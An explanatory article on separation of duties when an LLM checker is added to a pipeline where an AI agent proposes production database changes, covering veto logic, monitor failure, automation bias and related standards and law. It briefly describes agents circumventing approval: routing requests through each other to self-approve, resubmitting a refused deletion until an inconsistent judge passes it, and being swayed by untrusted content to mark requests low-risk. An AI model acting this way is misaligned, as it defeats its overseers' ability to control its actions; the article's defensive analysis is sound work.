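# Separation of duties when an automated checker is added to an AI-controlled pipeline

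## Background: who may propose, approve and carry out an action

Separation of duties is the rule that no party can complete a sensitive action alone. It began in accounting, where a clerk enters a payment and someone else approves it, and is now a standard control in computer security. It is also used for software agents, which are programs built around a large language model that can run commands, edit files and change records as well as write text. An organisation that gives an agent access to anything valuable will usually want someone else to approve its actions. A common next step is to add an automated checker, which examines each proposed action and returns a verdict. The argument for adding one, which sounds plausible, is that a checker can only refuse actions and so can only make the arrangement more cautious.

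A hypothetical company with an ordinary set-up keeps its customer accounts in a production database, the live database that its products depend on. An AI agent proposes changes to the database, such as adding a column or deleting accounts that nobody has used for years. An engineer reads each proposal and approves or rejects it. A deployment service, a conventional program with no discretion, runs any change marked as approved. Once a week, a colleague from another team reviews the log. After some months, the company adds a second language model, which reads every proposal and labels it safe or dangerous.

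### The four duties

Four parties shared the work before the checker was added. The agent (the proposer) suggests an action, the engineer (the approver) authorises it, the deployment service (the executor) carries it out, and the colleague with the log (the auditor) reviews the record afterwards. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, splits the work the same way among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. Jing takes the pattern from imperial China, where one department drafted, a second reviewed and a third executed. Jing's approver is a program with a file of 17 rules, so the approver need not be a person.

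Splitting the work follows a computer security principle known since the 1970s as separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more secure than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, and Roger Needham pointed out in 1973 that the idea applies to computers. In the database example, the agent may misread a request and propose to delete accounts that are still in use, but the accounts are deleted only if the engineer also misses the mistake.

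This protection depends on two conditions. First, the credentials for proposing a change and for approving it must have different holders. If the agent can also log in as the engineer, it can approve its own changes. Second, every change must go through the approval step. An agent with the database password in its settings can change the database without approval, however carefully the company designed the approval screen.

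David Clark and David Wilson applied separation of duties to commercial data processing in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their model, important data may change only through procedures that someone has certified as leaving the data in a valid state, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. This rule is meant to prevent fraud. A person with both powers could certify a procedure that pays invoices from a fictitious supplier and then run it, and every step would look proper. Under the rule, the same fraud requires an accomplice or a second person's mistake.

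Most organisations today meet separation of duties as control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under AC-5, an organisation identifies and documents the duties that need separating, then sets access rights to match. NIST gives the purpose as reducing abuse of authorised privileges and the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", so the control does little against two parties who work together. In the accompanying discussion, NIST adds that the staff who administer access rights should not also administer the audit function. NIST also advises organisations to look across all their systems, since a violation can span several of them. For example, an agent that cannot approve changes in the deployment service may still have administrator rights in the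 system that grants approval rights.

AC-5 concerns individuals and roles, and was written before agents of this kind existed. NIST did not list it among the controls changed in the August 2025 update of the catalogue. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* outlines a set of adaptations of the catalogue to AI, including for single-agent and multi-agent systems. Until those adaptations exist, whoever applies AC-5 to an agent has to decide which party the agent belongs with.

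GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* covers one such case, that of changes made by GitHub's coding agent. If a repository requires approvals, the person who asked the agent for a change may approve it, but that approval does not count towards the requirement, so someone else must approve it. This seems right, because an engineer who requested the change has a stake in the result and shares any misunderstanding behind the request, so the request and the approval would reflect only one party's judgement.

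Jing relays a warning from an industry analysis that agents, unlike people, can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through each other. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that extend and improve themselves, with some barriers against such self-approval. No agent in the system can grant permissions to itself, though it can grant them to agents it creates. The paper also sketches a software build in which the agent that builds a program cannot run it and the agent that runs it cannot alter it, but L3M does not require anyone to use this pattern.

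Both papers tie an approval to the exact bytes that will run. Otherwise, the executor could run something other than what the approver read, making the approval nearly useless. Jing also limits each approval to one use.

### What a checker takes in and what it returns

A checker can be a fixed rule (such as no deletions on a Friday), a classifier (a model trained to sort actions into categories), or an LLM judge (a large language model prompted or trained to give verdicts). Its input always includes the proposed action. It may also include the agent's reasons, an estimate of the impact and the history of the agent's actions. What the checker can catch depends heavily on which of these it receives. A checker that receives only the text of a command to delete every account unused since 2020 cannot detect that one of those accounts belongs to a customer with a ten-year contract. It needs the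 contract, or at least a count of the rows the command would delete.

The checker returns a verdict: allow, refuse or, in many designs, ask a person. In Jing's system, an unanswered request for human approval becomes a refusal after a fixed time. Fixed rules always return the same verdict on the same input, but LLM judges may not. Jing instructed three current models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) to require explicit approval before anything dangerous, and had each judge 150 actions five times. Of 2,249 completed calls, 85 produced no decision that a program could read. Even with the models' randomness setting at zero, repeated runs on the same action agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. A single test of an LLM judge on a dangerous action is therefore weak evidence of how it will judge the same action next time.

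A checker can be wrong in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it refuses. (Statisticians call these the false-negative and false-positive rates.) Jing's full system provides a small count of both:

| Actions tested | Let through | Stopped | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 dangerous | 9 | 108 | 7.7% missed |
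| 54 harmless | 48 | 6 | 11.1% false alarms |

The miss rate and the false alarm rate have different denominators, and neither is useful alone, since a checker that refuses every action misses nothing. The samples are small, so the true rates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 4.1% to 14.0% for misses and 5.2% to 22.2% for false alarms. The dangerous actions were deliberate attempts to get past the controls, so the miss rate may not apply to an agent's honest mistakes. Part of the count comes from a simulation of one component. When Jing ran a subset of the dangerous actions against the real component, 5 of 66 took effect, nearly the same rate, though the simulation and the real component often gave different results for individual actions.

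False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. A false alarm stops somebody's work and that person complains, while a miss looks like any other approved change until the damage shows. For this reason, designers of secure systems decided decades ago to deny access by default and list what to permit. A faulty list of permissions tends to refuse too much, which people soon notice, whereas a faulty list of prohibitions tends to allow too much and can go unnoticed for a long time. A checker that looks for signs of danger and passes everything else works like a list of prohibitions. The company will therefore hear about false alarms without trying, but it has to test the checker with dangerous proposals to learn the miss rate.

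### Where the checker can sit

In the database example, the new model could go in any of four places, and it would do a different job in each, even with the same error rates.

The checker could filter proposals before they reach the approver. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends this arrangement. An automated first pass removes proposals that break a stated policy, and human reviewers get the ambiguous remainder. The engineer has less to read and still authorises everything that runs. But the guidance also sorts actions into tiers, which the organisation defines in advance. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead on their own, medium-risk ones go ahead while an operator is aware of them, and only high-risk or irreversible ones wait for explicit approval. If the company let the checker assign the tiers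 instead, the checker could in effect approve a change by labelling it "low risk", and the engineer would never see it.

A filter also has to be placed where every proposal passes through it. For content filters between security domains, NIST prefers a single sequence of filters to parallel branches, because branches can result in material bypassing a filter or the filter never running.

The company could instead put the checker after the approver as an extra veto, so that the deployment service runs a change only if the engineer has approved it and the checker has not refused it. The engineer then decides without seeing the checker's verdict, but knows that a check will follow. Jing's results cleanly measure the effect of a veto in this position, although the veto there is a sandbox (an operating-system barrier that limits what a running program can touch), not a language model. With the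 rule-based gate alone, 36 of the 117 dangerous actions got through. The sandbox stopped 27 of those 36 and let through nothing that the gate had refused. It also caused all six false alarms, since the gate alone had refused no harmless actions.

Alternatively, the checker could replace the approver, so that its "safe" counts as the authorisation. A single setting can turn an AI reviewer's comment into an approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an AI reviewer whose assessment counts towards the required approvals only if someone enables that option. In the database example, one model would then propose the action and another would approve it, without the engineer's involvement.

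The last place for the checker is after the event, as an audit. It reads the log alongside the colleague, or in place of the colleague, and flags changes that should not have happened. Because it cannot prevent those changes, its value depends on how much of the harm is reversible. A company can restore deleted accounts from a backup but cannot recall customer data that has leaked. The audit also depends on a complete log. In an early version of Jing's system, records vanished when several processes wrote to the log at once, 9.66% of them with two writers and 31.32% with eight, until a fix brought the loss to zero. The log would have looked normal despite the missing records, so neither a human nor an automated auditor would have noticed the loss.

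### One safeguard or two

Separation of duties depends on how many parties have to fail before harm gets through, not on how many boxes are in the company's diagram. Adding a checker adds a box wherever it goes, but the number of parties that have to fail can change without anyone redrawing the diagram.

Suppose an engineer working alone misses 50 in every 1,000 dangerous proposals. We then add a checker that can veto proposals and has the miss rate from Jing's count, about 77 in 1,000. If the engineer keeps reading as carefully as before, and the two make mistakes independently, about 4 in 1,000 get past both. If the engineer learns that the checker usually catches things and starts approving whatever it lets through, all 77 in 1,000 get through, which is worse than having no checker. In both cases, only the engineer approves changes, and the log shows two checks on every change.

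In the careless version, the checker is a hidden single point of failure, a component whose failure alone lets harm through even though the design appears to have several safeguards. Inattention is only one possible cause. NIST asks that redundant filters also be independent, with different code, different supporting libraries and separate processes, because two filters built on the same faulty library can fail on the same file. Two language models with similar training may also fail on the same input, and so may an engineer and a checker who both rely on the agent's own summary of what a change does.

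The question for the company is whether a harmful change must still get past two parties that are each able and likely to stop it, or whether authority is now divided mainly in name and stopping the change depends on one component.

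## What a check that can only refuse guarantees

The company argues that a checker which can only refuse must make the pipeline more cautious. Part of this can be proved, however bad the checker is. But the proven guarantee covers less than the company is likely to assume, and the company can undo it without changing the checker.

### The veto rule

Under the veto rule, an action runs only if it has every approval it needed before and the checker does not refuse it. Let A be the set of actions that the existing approvals permit, and let C be the set that the checker passes. With the checker in place, the permitted set is A ∩ C, the actions that belong to both. Every action in A ∩ C is also in A, so adding the checker cannot permit any action that the existing approvals did not already permit.

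The guarantee holds however the checker decides. It holds even if the checker tosses a coin, or is an LLM judge that gives different verdicts on the same change on different days, because C is then whatever the judge passed on that occasion. If the checker passes everything, the same changes run as would have run without it, and if it refuses everything, no change runs. For the same set of proposals, adding a veto cannot let more dangerous changes through or stop fewer harmless ones.

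The proof assumes that both verdicts are about the same action, which is another reason to tie each approval to the exact bytes that will run.

### Deny-overrides

Access-control software has long used a similar rule. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines a standard language for writing access rules, including ways to combine the results when several rules apply to one request. Under the deny-overrides algorithm, a single Deny makes the combined result Deny, whatever the other rules return. ITU's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024), a newer edition from the UN's telecommunications agency, still includes this algorithm.

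Deny-overrides is the same as the veto rule only if the checker never issues a Permit. If no rule denies the request or fails with an error, a single Permit from any rule is enough to approve it. Suppose the engineer has not yet looked at a proposal, so the engineer's rule returns NotApplicable, and the checker returns Permit. The combined result is Permit, and the deployment service deletes the accounts with only a model's approval. To prevent this, the company can write the checker as a rule whose only possible effect is Deny. When the checker finds nothing wrong, it then returns NotApplicable, which doesn't affect the combined result, so the Permit has to come from the engineer.

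The standard also has a combining algorithm called permit-unless-deny, which allows anything that no rule denies. A single Deny still blocks a change, but a change now goes ahead if the engineer says nothing. The same choice applies to the deployment service, which acts on the decision. OASIS allows a "deny-biased" version, which runs a change only on an explicit Permit, and a "permit-biased" version, which runs a change unless there is an explicit Deny. The company needs the deny-biased version, which also stops a change if the checker fails with an error. Saying that the checker can block anything does not distinguish these configurations, because it is true of all of them.

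### The monotonic-veto lemma

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, proves a version of the result for LLM judges that assess factual claims rather than actions. Three language models read a claim and the evidence on it, then vote on whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. In the simpler of two systems, a definite verdict ("supports" or "refutes") stands only if the models' average confidence reaches a threshold. The second system adds a veto before that step. A separate model call (the validator) breaks the claim into parts and changes the verdict to "conflicting" if the evidence on any part is mixed. Because the veto can only remove definite verdicts and the threshold step is the same in both systems, the second system's definite verdicts at any fixed threshold are a subset of the first's.

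Xu's published rates imply that, at a threshold of 0.90, the simpler system gave a definite verdict on 82 of 285 claims and the system with the veto on 66. The lemma held, as it had to, but 9 of the 16 refusals were false alarms and only 7 removed wrong verdicts, going by the dataset's labels, which nobody has independently checked.

The lemma holds only if the threshold stays fixed. To compare the systems when both answered about equally often, Xu also ran the one with the veto at a lower threshold, 0.85. It then gave 80 definite verdicts, including 14 that the simpler system, at 0.90, would have withheld. Six of those 14 were wrong. The overall error rate hardly changed, at 20.0% with the veto and lower threshold and 20.7% without the veto. This was a reasonable way to run the experiment, but the lemma's guarantee would no longer apply to a company that likewise relaxed one control because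 it had added another.

The lemma also covers only definite verdicts. Xu's veto changes each verdict it refuses to "conflicting". That is harmless if nothing acts on that label, but if another program does, the veto can trigger actions that would not have happened without it.

Majority voting gives no such guarantee. Suppose the company had required two engineers to approve each change, then added the checker as a third voter, with two votes enough to proceed. A change that one engineer refused could go ahead with the votes of the other engineer and the checker. Xu's panel of three judges had a similar problem when it decided by majority, before any veto or threshold was added. Xu examined 27 cases in which the panel gave a definite verdict on evidence labelled as conflicting. In 13 of them, one judge had declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it. When Xu let any "conflicting"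 vote block a definite verdict, such errors fell from 18.7% to 10.0% of the conflicting claims, but correct verdicts on 100 claims with one-sided evidence also fell, from 78 to 67.

### Safety and liveness

A veto gives the kind of guarantee that computer scientists call a safety property, which requires that some bad thing never happens while a program runs. If the bad thing does happen, it happens at an identifiable point, and nothing the program does afterwards can put it right. An example is "The service never deletes an account without the engineer's approval." *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties, which require that some good thing eventually happens and that it remains possible however long the wait has been. "Every customer who asks for deletion eventually gets it" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove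 that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property, though either may be trivial.

Fifteen years later, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) applied this to mechanisms that watch a program step by step and can only stop it. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it must base its decision on what the program has done so far, and stopping the program cannot make a good thing happen. Extra refusals never break a safety property, since they only remove possible executions. Several monitors in a row enforce all of their policies together, so a second and a third checker would shrink the permitted set further. Schneider also gives the limiting case, a policy that rules out every execution; a database that nobody can change satisfies it.

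Liveness is much less robust to added checks. Alpern and Schneider show that two liveness requirements can be impossible to satisfy together, even though each is satisfiable alone. Something similar happens if one checker passes deletions only on odd-numbered days of the month and another only on even-numbered days. Every deletion goes through within a couple of days with either checker alone, but none ever goes through with both in force.

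A deadline such as "nobody waits more than a set number of seconds" is a safety property, because it is broken at an identifiable moment. But Schneider shows that no monitor of this kind can enforce it, since time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. If the company has promised to delete a customer's data within 30 days, refusing the deletion doesn't help keep that promise and uses up some of the 30 days.

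### More cautious than what?

A ∩ C is no larger than A, but A has to be what the company actually had before. Take 1,000 proposals, of which the engineer would approve 900 and refuse 100. The company's new classifier passes 850 of the 900 and 40 of the 100. The figures are invented, and the classifier is the same in every row:

| Where the company puts the classifier | Ran before | Runs now | Newly stopped | Newly permitted |
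|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the engineer, as a veto | 900 | 850 | 50 | 0 |
| Where nobody approved changes | 1,000 | 890 | 110 | 0 |
| In place of the engineer | 900 | 890 | 50 | 40 |

The classifier can allow changes that were previously refused only if it replaces the engineer. In that case, 40 changes that the engineer would have stopped now run, even though the total number of changes that run falls from 900 to 890. A manager who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the pipeline had become slightly stricter.

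The last two rows also end with the same pipeline, in which the classifier alone decides and 890 changes run. A company that previously had no approval step has gained a safeguard, while a company that previously had the engineer has replaced one safeguard with another. Inspecting the finished pipeline can't show which of these happened, so a claim that a checker "adds caution" is incomplete without a baseline. The baseline may also be stricter than any row of the table. If the company would never have given an agent access to the production database without a checker, no agent's change would have run before, and all 890 are new.

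How well a checker performs can also depend on its role. Xu tried the validator as a veto on the three judges and as the only judge. On the 100 claims with one-sided evidence, the judges alone got 78 right, the judges with the validator as a veto got 65, and the validator alone got 39. The validator could not weigh a side issue against the main question, a fault that was tolerable in a veto but serious in a sole judge. Fact-checking scores don't predict performance on database changes, but the company should still not assume that a classifier that has done well as a veto is ready to replace the engineer.

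### Five assumptions

The proof uses the same A before and after the checker is added, so it compares pipelines that differ only in the checker, but real pipelines may differ in other ways. If the approvals permit A′ once the checker is in place, the actions that may run are A′ ∩ C, and A′ may contain actions that A did not. The proof also covers only which actions may run, and a smaller set of actions does less harm only under further conditions. The claim that "the checker can only add caution" therefore rests on five assumptions.

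1. The other parties behave as before. This fails if the engineer, knowing that a check will follow, approves a deletion of 4,000 accounts after reading only its title.

2. Refusing is itself safe. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), who extend Schneider's analysis, state this openly: for the properties that interest them, "it will always be okay not to run the program in question". Schneider's monitor also stops the whole program, whereas the deployment service skips one change and carries on with the next. The checker might refuse a change that copies customer records to a new table and then pass the one that deletes the old table.

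3. Refused actions do not return until they pass. Repeated attempts at the same action cannot take the permitted set beyond A, but they can bring it most of the way back, so that the veto becomes a delay. The agent might submit the same deletion every hour until an inconsistent judge passes it.

4. The checker has no other powers. Bauer and colleagues also analyse monitors that can insert actions of their own, and these can enforce some requirements that a monitor limited to stopping the program cannot, such as releasing a resource that a program has held for too long. But an inserted action has not been through the approval step, so nothing guarantees that it is in A. If the checker "repairs" a deletion by rewriting its conditions, the deployment service runs a command that the engineer never read.

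5. The company drops no safeguard because of the checker. It would break this assumption if, after three quiet months, it cancelled the weekly review of the log on the ground that a model now reads every change.

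## Advisory and controlling outputs

The first assumption, that the engineer behaves as before, depends heavily on whether the checker's verdict is advisory or controlling. An advisory output informs a decision-maker who has the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. A controlling output determines what happens unless someone intervenes. A "recommendation" that nobody has time to question is a controlling output, so the wording on the screen doesn't show which kind a company has. Engineers who work on safety-critical software tell the two apart more reliably by working out what happens when the software is wrong.

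### How safety engineers grade software

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) is a standard for managing hazards in defence systems. It rates most hazards by the severity and probability of the possible accident. The department considers this insufficient for software, because a program is usually specific to one application and engineers can't estimate its failure rate from past failures as they can for a pump. The standard therefore grades software by accident severity and by how much control the software has over the equipment.

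There are five categories of control. To illustrate them, take a heated tank that will burst if the pressure rises too far.

1. Autonomous: a program controls the heater, and if it goes wrong the tank will burst before anyone or anything else can detect the fault and intervene.
2. Semi-autonomous: a program controls the heater, but independent safety mechanisms, such as a relief valve, have time to act. This category also includes a program that only displays the pressure, if an operator must respond to the display at once to prevent an accident.
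3. Redundant fault tolerant: a program issues commands to the heater, but someone or something else must complete each command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard. A program that supplies information for critical decisions also belongs here if it has similar safeguards around it.
4. Influential: a program displays information that the operator uses in making decisions, but the tank will not burst if the operator does nothing.
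5. No safety impact: a program neither controls anything hazardous nor supplies any information that matters for safety, such as one that records what the tank cost.

The category and the severity of the possible accident together give an index, in which a lower number means that the developers must do more work:

| Category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
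| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 2 they no longer have to analyse the code, and at index 3 they no longer have to analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires nothing further once safety engineers have confirmed that the software does not affect safety.

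A project that skips the required work must record the resulting risk as high at index 1, serious at index 2, medium at index 3 or low at index 4. The project's manager then decides whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. Analysing the code of an LLM judge at index 1 would reveal little about which deletions it will pass, because its behaviour comes mostly from its trained parameters. Candid reporting might therefore require the project to record a high risk.

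The 2012 edition is still in force, with one amendment, issued on 27 September 2023. The amendment's main purpose was to add the reduction of civilian harm. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists no changes to the software categories or the index. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A new edition, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and a senior council approved. Local safety rules that the Air Force (2026) issued on 1 May still refer to 882E.

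### When a display ranks with a controller

The second half of the semi-autonomous category matters most for an automated checker. It puts software that only displays information in the same category as software that controls equipment, if an operator must act on the display immediately. If the possible accident is catastrophic, such a display has index 1, the same as fully autonomous software, and its developers must analyse it down to the code. The operator still takes the final action, but has no time to do anything except what the display indicates.

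Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, calculated how likely an accident would be for each category. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. Smith assumed that the software always fails, a hardware safeguard fails one time in 10,000, and an operator fails one time in 1,000.

| Arrangement | Chance of an accident if the software fails |
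|---|---|
| Autonomous software | Certain |
| Software displays information, operator must act at once | 1 in 1,000 |
| Software controls equipment, two independent safeguards | 1 in 100 million |

On these figures, the display is 100,000 times more dangerous than the software that controls the equipment directly, because the software has two independent safeguards behind it and the display has only one hurried person.

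Even 1 in 1,000 may be too optimistic. Smith's calculation treats the operator's mistake as independent of the software's failure, but an operator cannot respond to an alarm that never appears. The Department of Defense describes this kind of display as one whose failure will allow the accident or not prevent it. If the display fails and the operator has no other way of knowing about the pressure, an accident is almost certain, as it is when autonomous software fails.

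The department also ranks ways of reducing a risk from most to least effective, and puts warnings fourth out of five. In the database example, the company could remove the hazard by not letting the agent delete accounts. Failing that, it could change the design so that deleted accounts remain recoverable for a month, or add a check that blocks dangerous deletions. A warning to the engineer ranks below all of these and above only training and written procedures. A company that replaces a blocking check with a warning therefore gets weaker protection, and may need to test the warning as thoroughly as the check.

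### Four outputs of the database checker

The standard doesn't bind a company that manages customer accounts, but the company can borrow its method. Suppose the hazard is that the checker labels a harmful deletion safe, and that the company rates the harm as critical, the second-highest severity. The same model with the same error rates could then fall into any of four categories:

| Checker's output | If the engineer does nothing | Closest category | Index |
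|---|---|---|---|
| A comment on the proposal | The change does not run | Influential | 4 |
| A warning about a change under way | The change continues | Semi-autonomous | 2 |
| A required pass, in addition to the engineer's approval | The change does not run | Redundant fault tolerant | 3 |
| An automatic approval | The change runs | Autonomous | 1 |

A checker's comment is advisory only if the engineer could decide well without it. If the proposal is 3,000 lines long and the engineer reads only the checker's summary, the summary largely determines the decision, even though the company calls it a comment.

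The warning applies to changes that start without approval while an engineer watches. If the checker flags a change as dangerous, the engineer has perhaps 60 seconds to stop it. If the checker misses a dangerous deletion, the engineer has no reason to stop it, and it finishes. A warning on a proposal that is still waiting for approval is just a more prominent comment, because nothing happens until the engineer decides.

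Under the veto rule, a change can't run without the checker's pass, but a wrong "safe" does harm only if the engineer also approves the change. Calling this arrangement "redundant fault tolerant" overstates the protection if the engineer is the only other safeguard, since that category requires several independent ones. But if nobody can overrule a refusal, the checker alone can stop the change, so its output is controlling for any harm from not acting, such as missing the deadline for deleting a customer's data.

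With automatic approval, the output is autonomous unless an independent check can stop the change before it takes effect. A 24-hour hold could make it semi-autonomous if a separate program used that time to count the affected accounts and block large deletions. The weekly log review would not, because the accounts would already have been deleted.

Smith's assumption that the software always fails can also be used to test the whole pipeline. Suppose the checker labels every dangerous proposal safe. With automatic approval, every dangerous proposal runs. With a required pass, the engineer still reviews each proposal, so only the dangerous ones that the engineer also misses run. But if the engineer has come to approve whatever the checker passes, a required pass has the same effect as automatic approval, even though the settings haven't changed.

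Smith points out that adding a hardware control or an operator check can move software to a lower category of control, which may reduce the required analysis and save money. The lower category is reasonable if the operator really checks, but the project saves the same amount if the operator doesn't. This gives projects a reason to overlook whether the check happens, so whoever assigns the category needs evidence of what the operator does.

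### The same distinction in European law

In 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered whether a score can count as a decision when someone else makes the formal decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain and erase some of the data behind the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

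Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

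The Court's main reason was that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision, and the lender that did make the decision couldn't explain the score because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at it. The ruling didn't ban such scores, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The Court set no figure for how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score.

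Most changes to a company's database are not decisions about a person, so Article 22 will rarely apply to them, though closing someone's account might qualify. The reasoning still applies by analogy to the engineer's role. If the person approving each change nearly always follows the checker and lacks the information to judge the case separately, their approval does not make the checker's output advisory.

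Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions.

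Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it makes the right party responsible for addressing that bias. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, and organisational and motivational factors contribute to it alongside design. A provider can put a notice about over-reliance on the approval screen, but it can't stop a customer from giving one engineer 300 approvals a day. The Act does require the organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

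Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as using face recognition to pick someone out of a crowd. An organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The rule is a form of separation of duties in which the software, however accurate, does not count as one of the two parties.

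None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including biometrics. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. Those for the listed uses, including the two-person rule, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028.

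### Current practice in software

The output of GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, can be advisory or controlling. By default, its review is a comment. If someone enables the option that makes its assessment count as an approval, its authority depends on how many approvals the repository requires. If one is enough, Copilot's approval could satisfy the requirement alone, which amounts to automatic approval unless another rule also applies. If the repository requires two, a person can still supply the second.

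*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that reviews pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and comments on them. It reviews every pull request within the company and more than 100,000 a day outside it. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The figure was 46% on pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent had written entirely.

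These figures suggest that the comments are advisory, since programmers often left the code alone. But they don't show how good the programmers' judgement was. Some of the comments they didn't act on may have been right, and they often made their changes with the help of OpenAI's coding agent. The figures also leave out clean reviews, in which the reviewer found nothing to criticise. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that the agent had written entirely, so the other 64% got clean reviews. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. A clean review would then be a controlling output, even if the reviewer's comments were still advisory.

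OpenAI also tuned the reviewer for an advisory role. The team accepted that it would find somewhat fewer real faults in return for raising fewer false alarms, because programmers will bypass a noisy tool. They value a comment by the harm it prevents if it is right, minus the effort of checking it and the harm of a false alarm if it is wrong. That makes sense when a programmer will read the code anyway. If the company used the same reviewer for automatic approval, every fault it missed would go straight into the product, so the higher miss rate would be much harder to justify. Trębacz and colleagues similarly note that the automated checks they use in training can be over-sensitive, and warn that using a single verifier for both training and code review risks failure in both.

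AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends that a model should not make the final decision on which actions need approval. Deterministic logic (fixed rules) determines how risky an action is. A language model's classification is an optional input that the deterministic layer checks again. The stated reason is that a model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request could be influenced to mark the request low-risk.

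In the database example, a rule could send any deletion of more than 100 accounts to the engineer. The model could also send smaller deletions to the engineer if they looked suspicious, but it could not exempt a large one. Its output could then add approvals but never remove them, the same one-way effect as a veto. This guidance is stricter than AWS's reliability guidance, which lets low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Here, only actions that read data run automatically by default, and even a low-risk change needs one reviewer.

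The Pentagon also requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical for security or safety. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes the instruction, which has been in force since 8 September 2026 and treats AI-generated code as unverified input. Like Article 14, the instruction specifies who must decide, but the required approval can still be a formality.

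### Testing whether an output is advisory

To find out whether its checker only advises, the company can look at how often the engineer overrides it and whether the engineer has the time, independent information and authority to do so.

Reviewers need enough time to evaluate each proposal. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to check a proposal to delete 4,000 accounts, checking 60 such proposals in a day would take 20 hours. AWS recommends recording when each reviewer was notified and when they responded. These times can reveal approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the proposal, but a slow response doesn't prove that the reviewer read it.

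Independent information is information that would let the engineer notice that the checker is wrong. AWS warns that showing reviewers only the proposed action turns review into a formality, and recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, the data sources and the likely consequences. This helps, but the agent's reasoning may contain the same mistake as its proposal. The engineer also needs information from another source, such as a count of affected accounts taken directly from the database and a list of those with active contracts.

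Authority means that the engineer can reject a change that the checker has passed, without asking permission or being blamed for the delay. Overruling the checker's refusal needs more care, because if the engineer can do it alone, the company is relying on the engineer for that change, as it did before it had a checker. The company could instead require a second person to agree.

The fourth item, the observed rate of overrides, is the easiest to measure and also to misread. The company should count separately how often the engineer rejects changes that the checker passed and how often the engineer approves changes that it flagged. Only the first count helps show whether anyone is catching the checker's misses. A low rate of these rejections shows very little, but a few well-reasoned ones do show that the engineer can disagree with the checker.

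Suppose the checker labels 1,000 proposals safe over three months and the engineer correctly rejects two of them. If only those two were dangerous, the engineer caught every dangerous proposal. If 40 were dangerous, the engineer caught one in 20. The override rate is 0.2% in both cases. A rate of zero could mean that the checker made no mistakes, that the engineer stopped reading, or that the screen has no working "reject" button. A high rate doesn't prove good oversight either, since an engineer may reject sound changes or dismiss correct warnings out of habit.

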